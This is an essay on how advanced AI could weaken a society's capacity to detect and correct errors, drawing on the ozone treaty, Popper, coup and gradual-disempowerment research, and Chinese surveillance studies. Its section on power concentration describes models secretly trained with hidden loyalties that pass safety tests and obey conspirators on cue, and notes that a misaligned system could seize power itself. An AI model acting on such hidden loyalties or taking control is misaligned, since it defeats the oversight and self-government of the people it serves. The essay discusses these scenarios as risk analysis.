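# How advanced AI could erode a society's capacity to adapt and correct course

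## What it takes for a society to notice and correct its mistakes

Adaptive capacity is how well and how quickly a society can change its practices when conditions change or a mistake is discovered. It has become a subject in AI governance because advanced AI may take over much of the work of finding errors and acting on them, such as checking, advising, reporting and administering. Societies could get better at correcting mistakes if AI does this work well, but they could also get worse at it gradually, without any single disaster.

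Correcting a mistake takes four steps. Somebody has to notice the error. People have to be able to contest the practice, in public or inside an institution, without losing their jobs or worse. Somebody with the authority has to order a change, and then people have to carry it out. Correction also requires a feasible alternative, meaning another supplier, method, skill or policy that people could use in place of the present one, and enough time to finish before the harm becomes permanent. In practice the steps overlap, and companies sometimes make a change before any authority orders it, but a failure at any one point is usually enough to leave the mistake in place.

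### The ozone case

Countries went through nearly the whole process of noticing and correcting a mistake when they phased out ozone-destroying chemicals.

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as a safer replacement for toxic and flammable refrigerants such as ammonia. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, put the value of the American CFC industry at $8 billion by the 1960s. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a warning that CFCs threatened the ozone that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they survive the lower atmosphere and drift up into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone. More ultraviolet radiation on the ground causes more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

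Industry fought hard against Molina and Rowland's findings on CFCs. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) give a year-by-year account of the dispute in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. They took part in the phase-out themselves, so their descriptions of its opponents deserve some caution. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents, and people in the industry worked to blacklist academics who spoke up. The challenge to CFCs survived because it did not depend on any one institution. An environmental group helped the chemists publicise their findings, shoppers boycotted aerosol sprays, and SC Johnson, a large maker of household products, broke with its own industry and advertised against CFCs. By the time American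 regulators banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, almost every American company had already switched.

But American regulators had authority only over the United States, and nobody yet had the power to order a change worldwide. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands passed their own bans, while the European Community settled in 1979 for a voluntary agreement to limit production, according to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Over the following decade, growth in other uses of the chemicals cancelled out the reductions from the aerosol bans.

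Scientists nearly missed the damage when it appeared in measurements seven years after the warning. In 1981 instruments at Japanese, British and other Antarctic stations recorded a drop of roughly 20% in ozone. None of the scientists there published the result or asked whether other stations had recorded it too. The readings were low again in 1982, this time from a satellite as well. Japanese researchers published the first report in 1984 but did not realize what it meant. The scientists who advised governments had not predicted a hole over Antarctica, so they were not following the Antarctic data. Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey finally sounded the alarm in May 1985, four years after the 1981 readings.

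When the alarm came, governments happened to have a framework treaty they could build on. The Vienna Convention, agreed two months earlier, mentioned CFCs only in an annex, as one of many substances that might affect the ozone layer. On 16 September 1987 some two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and halons (fire-fighting chemicals). They signed it before there was evidence tying the ozone hole to CFCs, according to course material from The Open University.

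Carrying out the treaty took decades. In 1987, a team of experts convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for less than $2 a kilogram, and that capturing and recycling the old chemicals would be even cheaper. Trade barriers gave countries outside the treaty a reason to join. From 1988, independent panels of scientists and engineers told governments how fast they could phase out the chemicals, and from 1990 a common fund paid the extra costs of developing countries. Governments had tightened the treaty through five amendments and six adjustments by 2016. Andersen and colleagues calculate that 99% of the controlled substances had been phased out by 2017.

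At every stage, it mattered that there was a feasible alternative and proof that it was feasible. European aerosol makers denied that substitutes for CFCs were available when European sprays sold in the United States were already free of them. That denial would have been much harder to answer if no American firm had given up CFCs first.

Society partly failed to correct ozone depletion in time. Willi and colleagues modelled a world that acted in 1975 with chemicals and techniques that were available then or soon after. In their scenario, manufacturers cut CFC propellants by 97% at once, technicians service refrigeration equipment properly, and from 1980 a milder compound replaces a fifth of one major CFC's use as a refrigerant. They then calculated how much ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would have reached the stratosphere. Over the poles, the peak is about 30% below the real one,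 and the ozone hole closes some 25 years sooner. But the peak still equals the level of about 1985, when the hole already existed. The two main CFCs last about 52 and 102 years in the atmosphere, and old foam and refrigerators keep leaking. So even acting at once on the first warning would have been too late to prevent the hole. This conclusion is stronger because the scenario generously assumes that rich and poor countries switch together.

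The same paper blames no one for the delay. In 1974 many scientists were unconvinced, nobody had a credible estimate of costs, and even those who were convinced expected no noticeable depletion until the middle of the next century. Early warnings usually involve this kind of doubt and distant harm, which is a large part of why they are hard to act on.

The treaty also contained a mistake. Its drafters exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because they thought only 0.5% escaped and expected production to fall. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports an April 2026 study that found this use rose 163% between 2000 and 2024, with about 3.6% of the chemicals escaping. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

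Catching this kind of problem takes long, dull, continuous measurement. The Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 in 2025, then the largest in a decade in 2026. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. One year's reading is therefore very weak evidence of whether the treaty works. The World Meteorological Organization warns that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). A society's ability to notice mistakes can therefore decay while the other three steps still work well.

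The ozone case is also unusual, and people remember it because it turned out fairly well. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies covering 1896 to 2000, describes many cases in which early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones, went unheeded.

### Mistakes that can and cannot be undone

In 1975, governments could restrict CFCs and later learn that Molina and Rowland were wrong, or wait and later learn that the two were right. If the restrictions proved unnecessary, factories could go back to making CFCs, with some expense and inconvenience. Waiting too long would be irreversible on any timescale that mattered to the people making the decision, because nobody can remove the chlorine from the stratosphere or make it leave faster.

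Reversibility is a matter of degree. The ozone layer will probably recover, and an extinct species will not. What counts for correction is whether people can undo a mistake at a bearable cost within the time they have. Where they can, it is often sensible to try something and see. Where they cannot, the sequence has to finish before the harm does, and it may have to start on weak evidence. (Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known its option value.)

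Adaptation also differs from resilience, which in the narrow sense means returning to the former state after a shock. Adaptation means changing to a different state because the old one no longer fits. A utility that restores power an hour after a storm is resilient, but if storms are getting worse every year and it keeps putting the same poles back in the same places, it is not adapting. The ozone case involved both. The aim was to return the atmosphere to its 1980 state, and industry worked toward this by changing how it operated. About 85% of the old uses moved to quite different technology or better containment, or ended altogether.

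Resilience is different from the ability to correct mistakes, and can work against it. A government that recovers quickly from every protest is resilient, but its citizens may be unable to change anything. If AI makes institutions steadier, that is beneficial only where the institutions were already doing the right thing or where people can still change them.

### From removable rulers to collective learning

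The philosopher Karl Popper put error correction at the centre of politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He asked how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought this a better question than who should rule, which political thinkers had asked since Plato, because any answer to that question will sometimes produce such rulers. His test of a democracy was whether citizens can remove the government without bloodshed, so an election that can do this is worth having even if it does not pick the best candidate. He likewise preferred limited reforms, whose results people can check and reverse, to grand designs that they cannot.

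Popper's test concerns mainly the power to order a change. Recent work on AI spreads the requirement over more of the sequence. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, reviews 72 works on how countries keep control of the AI they depend on, and proposes that a society's capacity to learn collectively rests on five conditions. Its institutions must

1. recognise and retain relevant knowledge,
2. transmit that knowledge to other institutions,
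3. protect challenges that could have real consequences,
4. authorise correction, and
5. preserve a feasible alternative or a way out.

Most of this corresponds directly to the steps above, but it usefully adds transmission, which the word "notice" obscures. The Antarctic stations of 1981 met the first condition but not the second.

Tran illustrates the difference between the later conditions with two imaginary hospitals that have each bought an AI system. In one, an oversight committee can order the system's suspension, but the hospital cannot safely run the service without it. In the other, switching systems would be technically easy, but nobody has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. Neither hospital can change course, but the first needs a fallback and the second needs a decision-maker, so the remedy for one would not help the other.

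He is strict about what counts as evidence that a condition holds. An advisory panel does not satisfy the fourth condition if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. A list of rival vendors is weak evidence of an alternative, and a migration that staff have tested is much stronger. A change of supplier does not show that anyone learned anything, because a budget cut may have caused it. He defines an alternative as feasible only relative to a particular decision, budget and deadline.

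Tran calls the five conditions theoretical propositions. He chose his sources by judgement rather than by a search that others could repeat, and he acknowledges that the national statistics he examines largely don't measure how correction works. Nobody has shown that countries that meet the five conditions recover from mistakes faster, so the conditions are best treated as a list of things to investigate.

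*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, July 2026) argues that the most consequential AI safety failure may be the erosion of the means by which people and institutions detect, contest and correct error, rather than any single catastrophic output. Obviously broken systems rarely spread, but people come to trust a system that is right nearly all the time, and its serious failures are too rare to bring that trust back down to what the system deserves. Meanwhile, human reviewers still sign off each decision but no longer have the time, evidence or expertise to disagree, an arrangement Kasneci and Kasneci call fictional human oversight. Errors that a working institution would have caught now go uncorrected, so a modest error rate in the model leads to a large error rate in practice.

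This is also an argument, not a measurement. The paper is presented as a perspective piece and explicitly does not estimate how common these failures are. Several parts of the argument have evidence behind them (the paper cites studies in which users accept wrong AI recommendations, for instance), but the claim that an eroded ability to correct mistakes is a greater danger than a single catastrophic output does not. That ranking may not need settling, since a catastrophic output does far more damage in a place that has lost the ability to catch it. The paper also notes a difficulty in testing the claim. If reviewers approve nearly everything an AI system proposes, the approval rate alone cannot show whether the system is very good or the review is a formality.

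### Where AI could break the sequence

People can contest the decisions of governments and firms partly because those institutions need their cooperation. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse an order, and customers can stop buying a product. AI that does the work of those people would let governments and firms manage without their cooperation, which would make decisions harder to contest and weaken anyone else's power to order a change. Reliance on AI can also leave a society without a feasible alternative. Once the old skills have lapsed and the old suppliers have closed, people may have the authority to switch a system off but no practical way to do so.

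A society is less able to notice mistakes when many decision-makers use the same few AI systems, because when everyone makes the same mistake at once, there is no differing result to compare it with. This ability also weakens, more slowly, when AI optimises hard for what people currently want, usually through a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as clicks for satisfaction. The proxy keeps looking good while people meet less of what might have led them to object. Lock-in, where a set of values or a regime becomes extremely hard or impossible to replace, removes the authorising step, which is the situation Popper most wanted to prevent. Accidents use up the money, trust and trained staff needed to carry out a response to the next one. The pace of AI development affects all four steps because it determines how much time there is to complete them.

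## How AI lets governments and firms do without people's cooperation

The need for other people's cooperation restrains governments and firms even when nobody refuses. A leader who expects soldiers to disobey, workers to strike or officials to leak to the press will often drop a bad plan before announcing it. If AI does their work, the leader has much less to fear from them.

The protection that comes from needing people's cooperation is easy to overlook because very little of it appears in law. Constitutions may guarantee elections and free speech, but not that a tax office will need thousands of clerks, some of whom would object to auditing the government's critics.

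### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a minister gives an illegal order that needs the help of 20 people, any one of whom can stop it by refusing. If each person refuses with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the order goes through with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If AI does most of the work and the minister needs only three people, the probability rises to $0.9^3$, or about 73%, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before. In general, when $n$ people each refuse independently with probability $p$, the order goes through with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls quickly as $n$ grows even if most people are inclined to comply.

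Real refusals are not independent, because people in one ministry have the same boss, hear the same news and fear the same punishment. Suppose that half the time they are all too frightened to refuse, and that the other half of the time each refuses with probability 0.2. The average chance that any one person refuses is still 0.1, but the order now goes through 51% of the time with 20 people and 76% with three. Cutting the staff from 20 to three therefore raises the order's chance of success by 25 percentage points, compared with 61 in the first calculation. Assuming independence exaggerates how much protection a large staff provides, and so how much AI would take away.

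The simple version also omits two reasons to worry more about AI. A minister who needs only three people can pick the three most loyal, and if each has a 2% chance of refusing, the order goes through 94% of the time. Someone who would never refuse openly might still leak the plan, but fewer people can leak it when fewer know about it.

AI systems might also refuse orders, but copies of one model that receive the same order will tend to all comply or all refuse. If a thousand copies all refuse together 10% of the time, the order is still carried out the other 90%, so they give about as much protection as one human clerk with the same chance of refusing.

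A single refusal could matter most with nuclear weapons. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, correctly reported a satellite warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that such human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could leave any room for it. Commanders will find AI faster and possibly cheaper than human operators, and keeping people in place may come to look irresponsible. The paper suggests that each country should insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control of their weapons. An enemy officer who can refuse to fire protects the people he would be firing at. Compliance would be hard to check, because from outside an officer with a real power to refuse looks much like one who presses a button when the system tells him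 to.

### Seizing power on purpose

Power concentration means that a few people or organisations gain control that others can no longer check or remove. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to gain such control over a single country, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed accomplices, and plotters have to recruit them without being betrayed. The paper describes three ways in which AI could remove the need to recruit them.

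A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Each replacement might be legal and save money. If he later ordered the army to close the parliament, nobody would be left in the chain of command to object. Obedient systems also appeal to leaders with no such plans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists this obedience among the ordinary reasons for governments to adopt AI, because systems that stay under control do not build their own power bases, take bribes or challenge orders out of conviction.

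Hidden loyalties would work differently, because the officials who deploy the system would not know about them. People inside an AI company could train a model to secretly serve them. The model could pass its safety tests and be sold to the army, then act for the conspirators only when they told it to. An auditor would have to find behaviour that appears only in circumstances the conspirators chose. If AI systems also help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

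The last way is through exclusive access to a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems at a given time). A few people in a company or a ministry might have a model that nobody else can use, and apply it to hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. They would be much better than their opponents at gaining power, so they would not need to replace anyone's soldiers at first, and they could keep gaining power until a coup became possible.

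*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that politicians already in office (in a "self-coup"), employees of the companies that build automated armies, or foreign enemies could try to seize power. Foreign enemies would find hacking particularly attractive because it would give them control of an automated army as well as depriving its owner of it. The paper also describes a slower, legal route, in which a leading firm or country files patents on an unprecedented scale or uses its temporary influence to write regulations that keep it ahead, though such a lead may not be permanent.

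These arguments concern AI systems that do not yet exist in the form required. An automated coup needs AI that can reliably do the work of soldiers and administrators without constant human correction. It also needs plotters who trust the AI. A reader's comment under the summary of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, an online forum, points out that people who seize power through AI cannot easily use other people to control that AI while they do so, which makes it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. This risk might deter careful plotters but not reckless ones, and the public loses control whether the plotter or the AI ends up in charge.

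An obvious remedy is to train AI systems to refuse, which would restore some of the check provided by the soldiers and clerks they replace. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how it wants them to behave, includes a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, shares the aim but thinks that relying on a model's character is "doomed to fail". He gives his reasons in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an essay written in a personal capacity. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance benefited American civil liberties, but he would not want an AI that could decide to leak secrets, and thinks it undemocratic for a company to build one. He also argues that a model in a classified facility knows only what its users give it, while a human worker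 can go home, talk to a neighbour and read the news. And because military users need predictable systems, there will be pressure to supply them with models that refuse less.

Barak's most convincing argument is that a model may not know what its task is part of. Somebody could divide a coup into a thousand tasks that each look like ordinary administration, and a model that saw only one of them would have no grounds for refusing. But a model needs very little context to recognise a blatant order, such as an instruction to fire on a legislature. Training models to refuse such orders seems worth doing even if it stops only careless plotters. Barak treats a model's character as one part of making AI safe, and puts most of his hope in giving legislatures, courts and the press strong AI of their own.

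### Losing influence without a coup

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without anyone seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions cannot function without human work and thought. This dependence forces them to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. It is hard to appreciate because no society has ever been without it.

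Firms depend on people to do the work and to spend their wages on what firms sell. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and because the buyer also has paid work. If AI does most of the work, workers no longer receive most of the money, and people with less to spend have less say in what firms produce. Strikes lose their force when AI can do the strikers' jobs. Firms that would rather keep people in charge have trouble doing so, because competitors that let AI choose investments and suppliers can move faster.

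Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones. If the model is right, several years of rising wages would be little guide to what comes next. But the model assumes that AI takes over every task within a fixed period. If people keep some tasks, wages need not collapse.

People might remain comfortable, or grow richer, while directing an ever smaller part of the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they could not afford necessities, even though the economy was producing more than ever.

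Culture is the hardest part of the argument to make precise. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. This limited how harmful they could be, because a community that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to fail, and the ideology tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, select and pass on material could weaken that limit. They could also spread harmful ideas faster than people learn to resist them.

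Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models will now adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the case is fairly weak evidence that a culture can do without people, since Sydney spread because people found it funny or alarming. But it does show a cultural pattern surviving partly because machines reproduce it easily.

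People could lose influence even while human culture flourishes. For example, the artists of many Indigenous peoples in North America now have better tools and wider audiences than before, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states that govern them.

The state depends on its citizens to pay taxes, provide security and make the law work. Rulers who needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and so needs less from its citizens. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics.

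Security forces can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do, which limits how badly it can treat them and their families. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would impose neither restraint. Surveillance could also let the government break up a protest before it grew large enough to matter. AI that drafts and interprets legislation could produce laws so complicated that citizens need AI to understand them. Elected politicians would likewise ask AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. People might not object, because much of this could come with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

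These institutions now often keep each other in check, as when states regulate markets and public opinion restrains states. But firms can also influence both the state and the public. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape policy and attitudes to smoking. A firm that profits from replacing workers has the same reason to lobby for laws that let it continue, and more money to lobby with as its profits grow. A remedy for one problem can also create another. If the state polices AI-generated propaganda to protect its citizens, it gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more control over the state also gives more control to anyone who can manipulate them.

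No one has measured this process as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that future work track indicators such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. The comparison with oil states also depends on the order of events, since Norway already had elections and independent courts when it found oil, and it kept them. Today's democracies have these institutions too, so an optimist could expect them to last, but the AI in this argument would replace police officers, judges and civil servants, which Norway's oil did not do.

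Gradual automation also makes a deliberate seizure of power easier. A government that automates its police to save money removes officers who might have refused to take part in a later coup, even if no one was planning one at the time.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Quantitative evidence exists for facial recognition, an older and narrower technology than advanced AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local governments in China buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. The study uses 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources reported between 2014 and 2020, and almost three million government procurement contracts. About 28,000 of these contracts were between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. In one, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system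 that would cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation in the data, purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it more than anticipating it.

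It was harder to find out whether the AI reduced unrest. Police buy more AI where there has been unrest, and those places tend to have more unrest later, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. They used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather variables and unrest elsewhere in China best predicted local unrest. Then they checked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more police AI.

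An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. The estimate of a quarter is statistically fragile. It is significant only at the lenient 10% level in the basic analysis, though it reaches the usual 5% level after adjusting for differences in population.

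The study also tested other explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose simply because well-run or technologically advanced places have fewer protests. Past unrest did not explain the pattern either. But police AI was not assigned to prefectures at random, and those that bought a lot of it may differ from others in ways the study could not test.

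Police departments that had bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is what we would expect if AI were reducing the number of people a government needs on the street, but the result covers only new recruits, and desk officers can still leak information. The contracts also helped the firms. Within two years of a first contract from a police force in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced around ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49%, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. So spending on political control also funded better technology, the kind of reinforcement between state and economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe in general terms.

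Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data also count incidents rather than grievances. If people in a city stop protesting about a corrupt official because cameras would identify them, the official is still corrupt, and the central government may be less likely to find out.

Recent reports describe wider use of AI for political control. *The Party's AI*, a report cited in Schneier on Security's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025), covers the areas in which China's Communist Party expanded its use of advanced AI fastest between 2023 and 2025. It warns that systems developed in China are unlikely to stay there, because China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (February 2026) describes a patent by police in Fujian province for a system that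 combines acoustic sensors, surveillance cameras and official reports to detect "potential mass incidents" early. The patent shows what the police would like to do, but not whether the system works or whether anyone has installed it.

Recent work on AI in administration is mostly theoretical. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that leaders in conflicts other than those between great powers will become more willing to give AI systems sensitive information and the authority to act. AI could then take over intelligence, coordination and administrative jobs from people who would have provided some oversight. The paper also allows that AI could instead improve record keeping, reduce corruption and strengthen institutions. Much depends on whether AI helps human overseers or replaces them. In terms of the earlier calculation, all 20 officials can still refuse if AI only prepares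 their files, but only three can if it replaces the other 17. Even keeping all 20 protects nobody if they just approve whatever the system proposes, which Kasneci and Kasneci call fictional human oversight.

### Whether the ballot is enough

People whose labour has lost its value can still vote, and they could vote themselves a share of what AI produces. Barak makes this argument in response to the fear of a "permanent underclass", people whom AI has deprived of both work and any chance of rising. Many economists doubt that such a class is economically plausible, according to an opinion piece he cites, but Barak argues that even if it were, a democracy would not put up with it for long. Few members of either American party oppose redistribution on principle, and dislike of AI is one of the few things that voters of both parties share. If AI caused most voters serious economic pain, the government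 would have to respond, and the growth that came with AI would give it the money.

States do not always neglect people whose labour they do not need. In democracies, pensioners do little paid work and receive large payments from the state, but politicians still court them because they vote.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. Today a government depends on its citizens' taxes, so it has to worry about their cooperation. If citizens depended on government payments instead, the government could threaten to reduce their income, and they would have no wages to fall back on and no taxes to withhold. The payments would depend entirely on the state staying responsive to citizens when it had less reason to. Pensioners avoid this partly because the state still needs millions of workers, soldiers and officials, many of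 whom are the pensioners' children.

Economists who doubt that a permanent underclass will form could therefore be right, and the concern about power would remain, because a population can be well off and still unable to change its government. Barak's argument assumes that the country stays democratic, and he explains why he worries about that assumption. One of his examples is a tax agency made up of AI systems that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if the government told them to pursue its political opponents.

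He also thinks the institutions meant to restrain a government may not keep up with it. Existing laws do not account for AI's ability to conduct mass surveillance, identify people from supposedly anonymous data, or make very large numbers of important decisions automatically. In the United States, legislators and judges have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

AI can speed up an agency's decisions without speeding up the courts that review them. Suppose an agency's staff decide 1,000 cases a month, 2% of which are appealed, and a court can hear 20 appeals a month, just enough to keep up. If the agency uses AI to decide 100,000 cases a month and the appeal rate stays the same, there will be 2,000 appeals, and the court will need more than eight years to hear a single month's worth. People would still have the right to appeal and judges would keep their powers, but for most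 people the agency's decision would be final. Legislators face a similar problem when an agency changes its practice every week and a committee holds hearings twice a year.

Courts and parliaments could still check an executive that uses AI. They could use AI too, and could require an agency to slow down until they have caught up. But an executive can often start using AI on its own authority, while a court may need new rules and a bigger budget first, and in many countries other branches of government control that budget.

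### Whether a strong centre corrects faster

Refusal also blocks good orders. If a sensible reform needs the agreement of 20 offices and each blocks it with probability 0.1, it gets through 12% of the time, as often as the minister's illegal order. People who want governments to act quickly on a pandemic or a failing bank reasonably complain that too many people can say no. AI that carried out decisions promptly and consistently could help with the last step of correction.

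It is less clear how far central authority explains how quickly societies correct course. Barak contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change. Many of the same governments dealt with both under the same constitutions, so the difference must be partly due to the problems themselves. COVID-19 was sudden and visible, while climate change is gradual and politically contested.

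A strong central government also has to find out when it is wrong. In December 2022 the Chinese government abandoned most of its strict COVID-19 controls within weeks, probably much faster than a divided legislature could have. The reversal came shortly after street protests in several cities, though how much they contributed is uncertain. If they did contribute, the quick reversal depended on the kind of unrest that governments can suppress with facial recognition. A ruler who can change course quickly can also refuse to, which is why Popper cared more about whether citizens could remove a ruler than about how efficiently the ruler governed. The case for central authority is strongest in the narrow set of situations where the error is obvious, the remedy is known, and somebody can remove leaders who do not act.

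### Restricting AI or spreading it

Measures against one danger from AI can make another worse. Barak describes this as a choice between control and distribution. Fear that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon, or that AI systems will escape human control, is a reason to limit the best models to governments and trusted organisations, keep research secret and restrict open models, which anyone can download. Fear of concentrated power is a reason to give the public wide access and make governments and AI companies disclose how they use AI internally.

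Barak sketches one rough way a government could end up concentrating power without intending to. People blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and withdraws all new models from general use, partly because it wants the computing power for itself. Only AI companies and national security agencies now have frontier models, and China starts a secret programme in response. The two countries race in secret until one believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. The early steps are fairly ordinary reactions to one another, and they are enough to produce the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, well before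 either country considers striking first.

He prefers narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, so he wants defenders to have it quickly. He is less sure about biological weapons, and sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to allow time for better defences. He is wary of anything that leaves fewer companies competing, and thinks even a pause in development might entrench the firms that lead when it begins. He considers secret government work a more dangerous use of powerful models than public release, and disagrees with those who would allow the first but not the second. He argues that a technology reliable enough for national security, or for training its own successor, should be reliable enough to release with good safeguards.

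That last argument is weaker than it sounds. Barak acknowledges that a model with a billion users faces different attacks from a model with a few hundred vetted users, and that one user in a billion is enough to start an epidemic. He also works for a company that sells access to its models, though this does not make him wrong about the danger of secrecy.

Wide access to advanced AI would reduce some of the dangers described above, but it would do little to preserve people's power to refuse cooperation. Journalists, opposition parties and courts with good AI would be harder to outmanoeuvre, so a small group would gain less from having a frontier model. These institutions would also have a better chance of detecting a hidden loyalty in their government's AI systems, if they could examine them. Citizens could use AI to notice bad decisions sooner and argue against them better, but this would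 not give them anything to withhold if the state no longer needed their labour. To preserve the power to refuse, a country would have to keep enough people in jobs where they can block an action by refusing, for example as soldiers who must authorise the use of force or officials who must sign arrest orders. It would also have to accept that it will sometimes be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not do this.

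## How reliance on AI removes the means of going back

An organisation can lose the ability to give up a technology without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a city's benefits office starts using an AI system to assess applications. The system works faster than the staff and makes fewer mistakes, so managers give it more cases. Within a few years, most of the caseworkers have left or are out of practice. The office stops training new ones and lets the licence for its old software lapse. The housing department and the tax office build their own procedures on the system's output. Then an auditor finds that the system wrongly rejects many applicants with a particular disability. Everyone agrees the fault is serious, and the council has the authority to switch the system off, but hardly anybody is left who could assess applications by hand.

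Suppose the fault does £2 million of harm a year, and the city plans to replace the system in five years anyway, so keeping it until then would do £10 million of harm. In the system's first year, when the old staff and software were still there, going back would have cost £3 million, and the city would have done it. Now it would cost £15 million, because the office would have to recruit and train caseworkers and two other departments would have to rebuild their procedures. The fault is as serious as before, but dropping the system would now cost more than the harm from keeping it.

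The people who decide may not count all the harm either. If rejected applicants bear £1.5 million of the £2 million annual cost and the office considers only its own budget, it counts only £2.5 million over five years and would have kept the system even in the first year.

The office could ask the supplier to fix the fault, and often that will be enough. But a supplier that knows its customer cannot leave has less reason to hurry. Without experienced caseworkers, the office also has to rely on the supplier to tell it whether the repair worked.

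### Why an early lead can last

Users can also get stuck with a worse system because of what other people have chosen, as the economist W. Brian Arthur explained in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. An AI system might become more valuable because more companies write software that works with it, or more job applicants already know how to use it.

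Suppose system A gives each user a benefit of 10 plus 0.1 for every user it has, and system B gives 12 plus the same 0.1 per user. B is better whenever the two have the same number of users. But A comes out first, and 30 people join it. The next person would get 13 from A and 12 from B, so she picks A, which makes A more attractive to the person after her. If 100 people end up using A, they get 20 each, although they would have got 22 each if they had all used B.

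All 100 users would gain by moving to B together, but anyone who moved alone would drop from 20 to about 12. An individual gains by moving only after about 40 others have moved. If retraining staff and transferring records costs each user more than 2, moving is not worthwhile even if everyone moves at once. Choosing B at the beginning would have been much easier.

Arthur's own model adds chance by having people arrive in random order, some preferring one technology and some the other. At first they all choose the one they prefer, and the lead goes back and forth. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead that its popularity outweighs everyone's preferences, and every newcomer chooses it. Nobody can predict at the start which technology will win, and it may not be the one that would have served people best.

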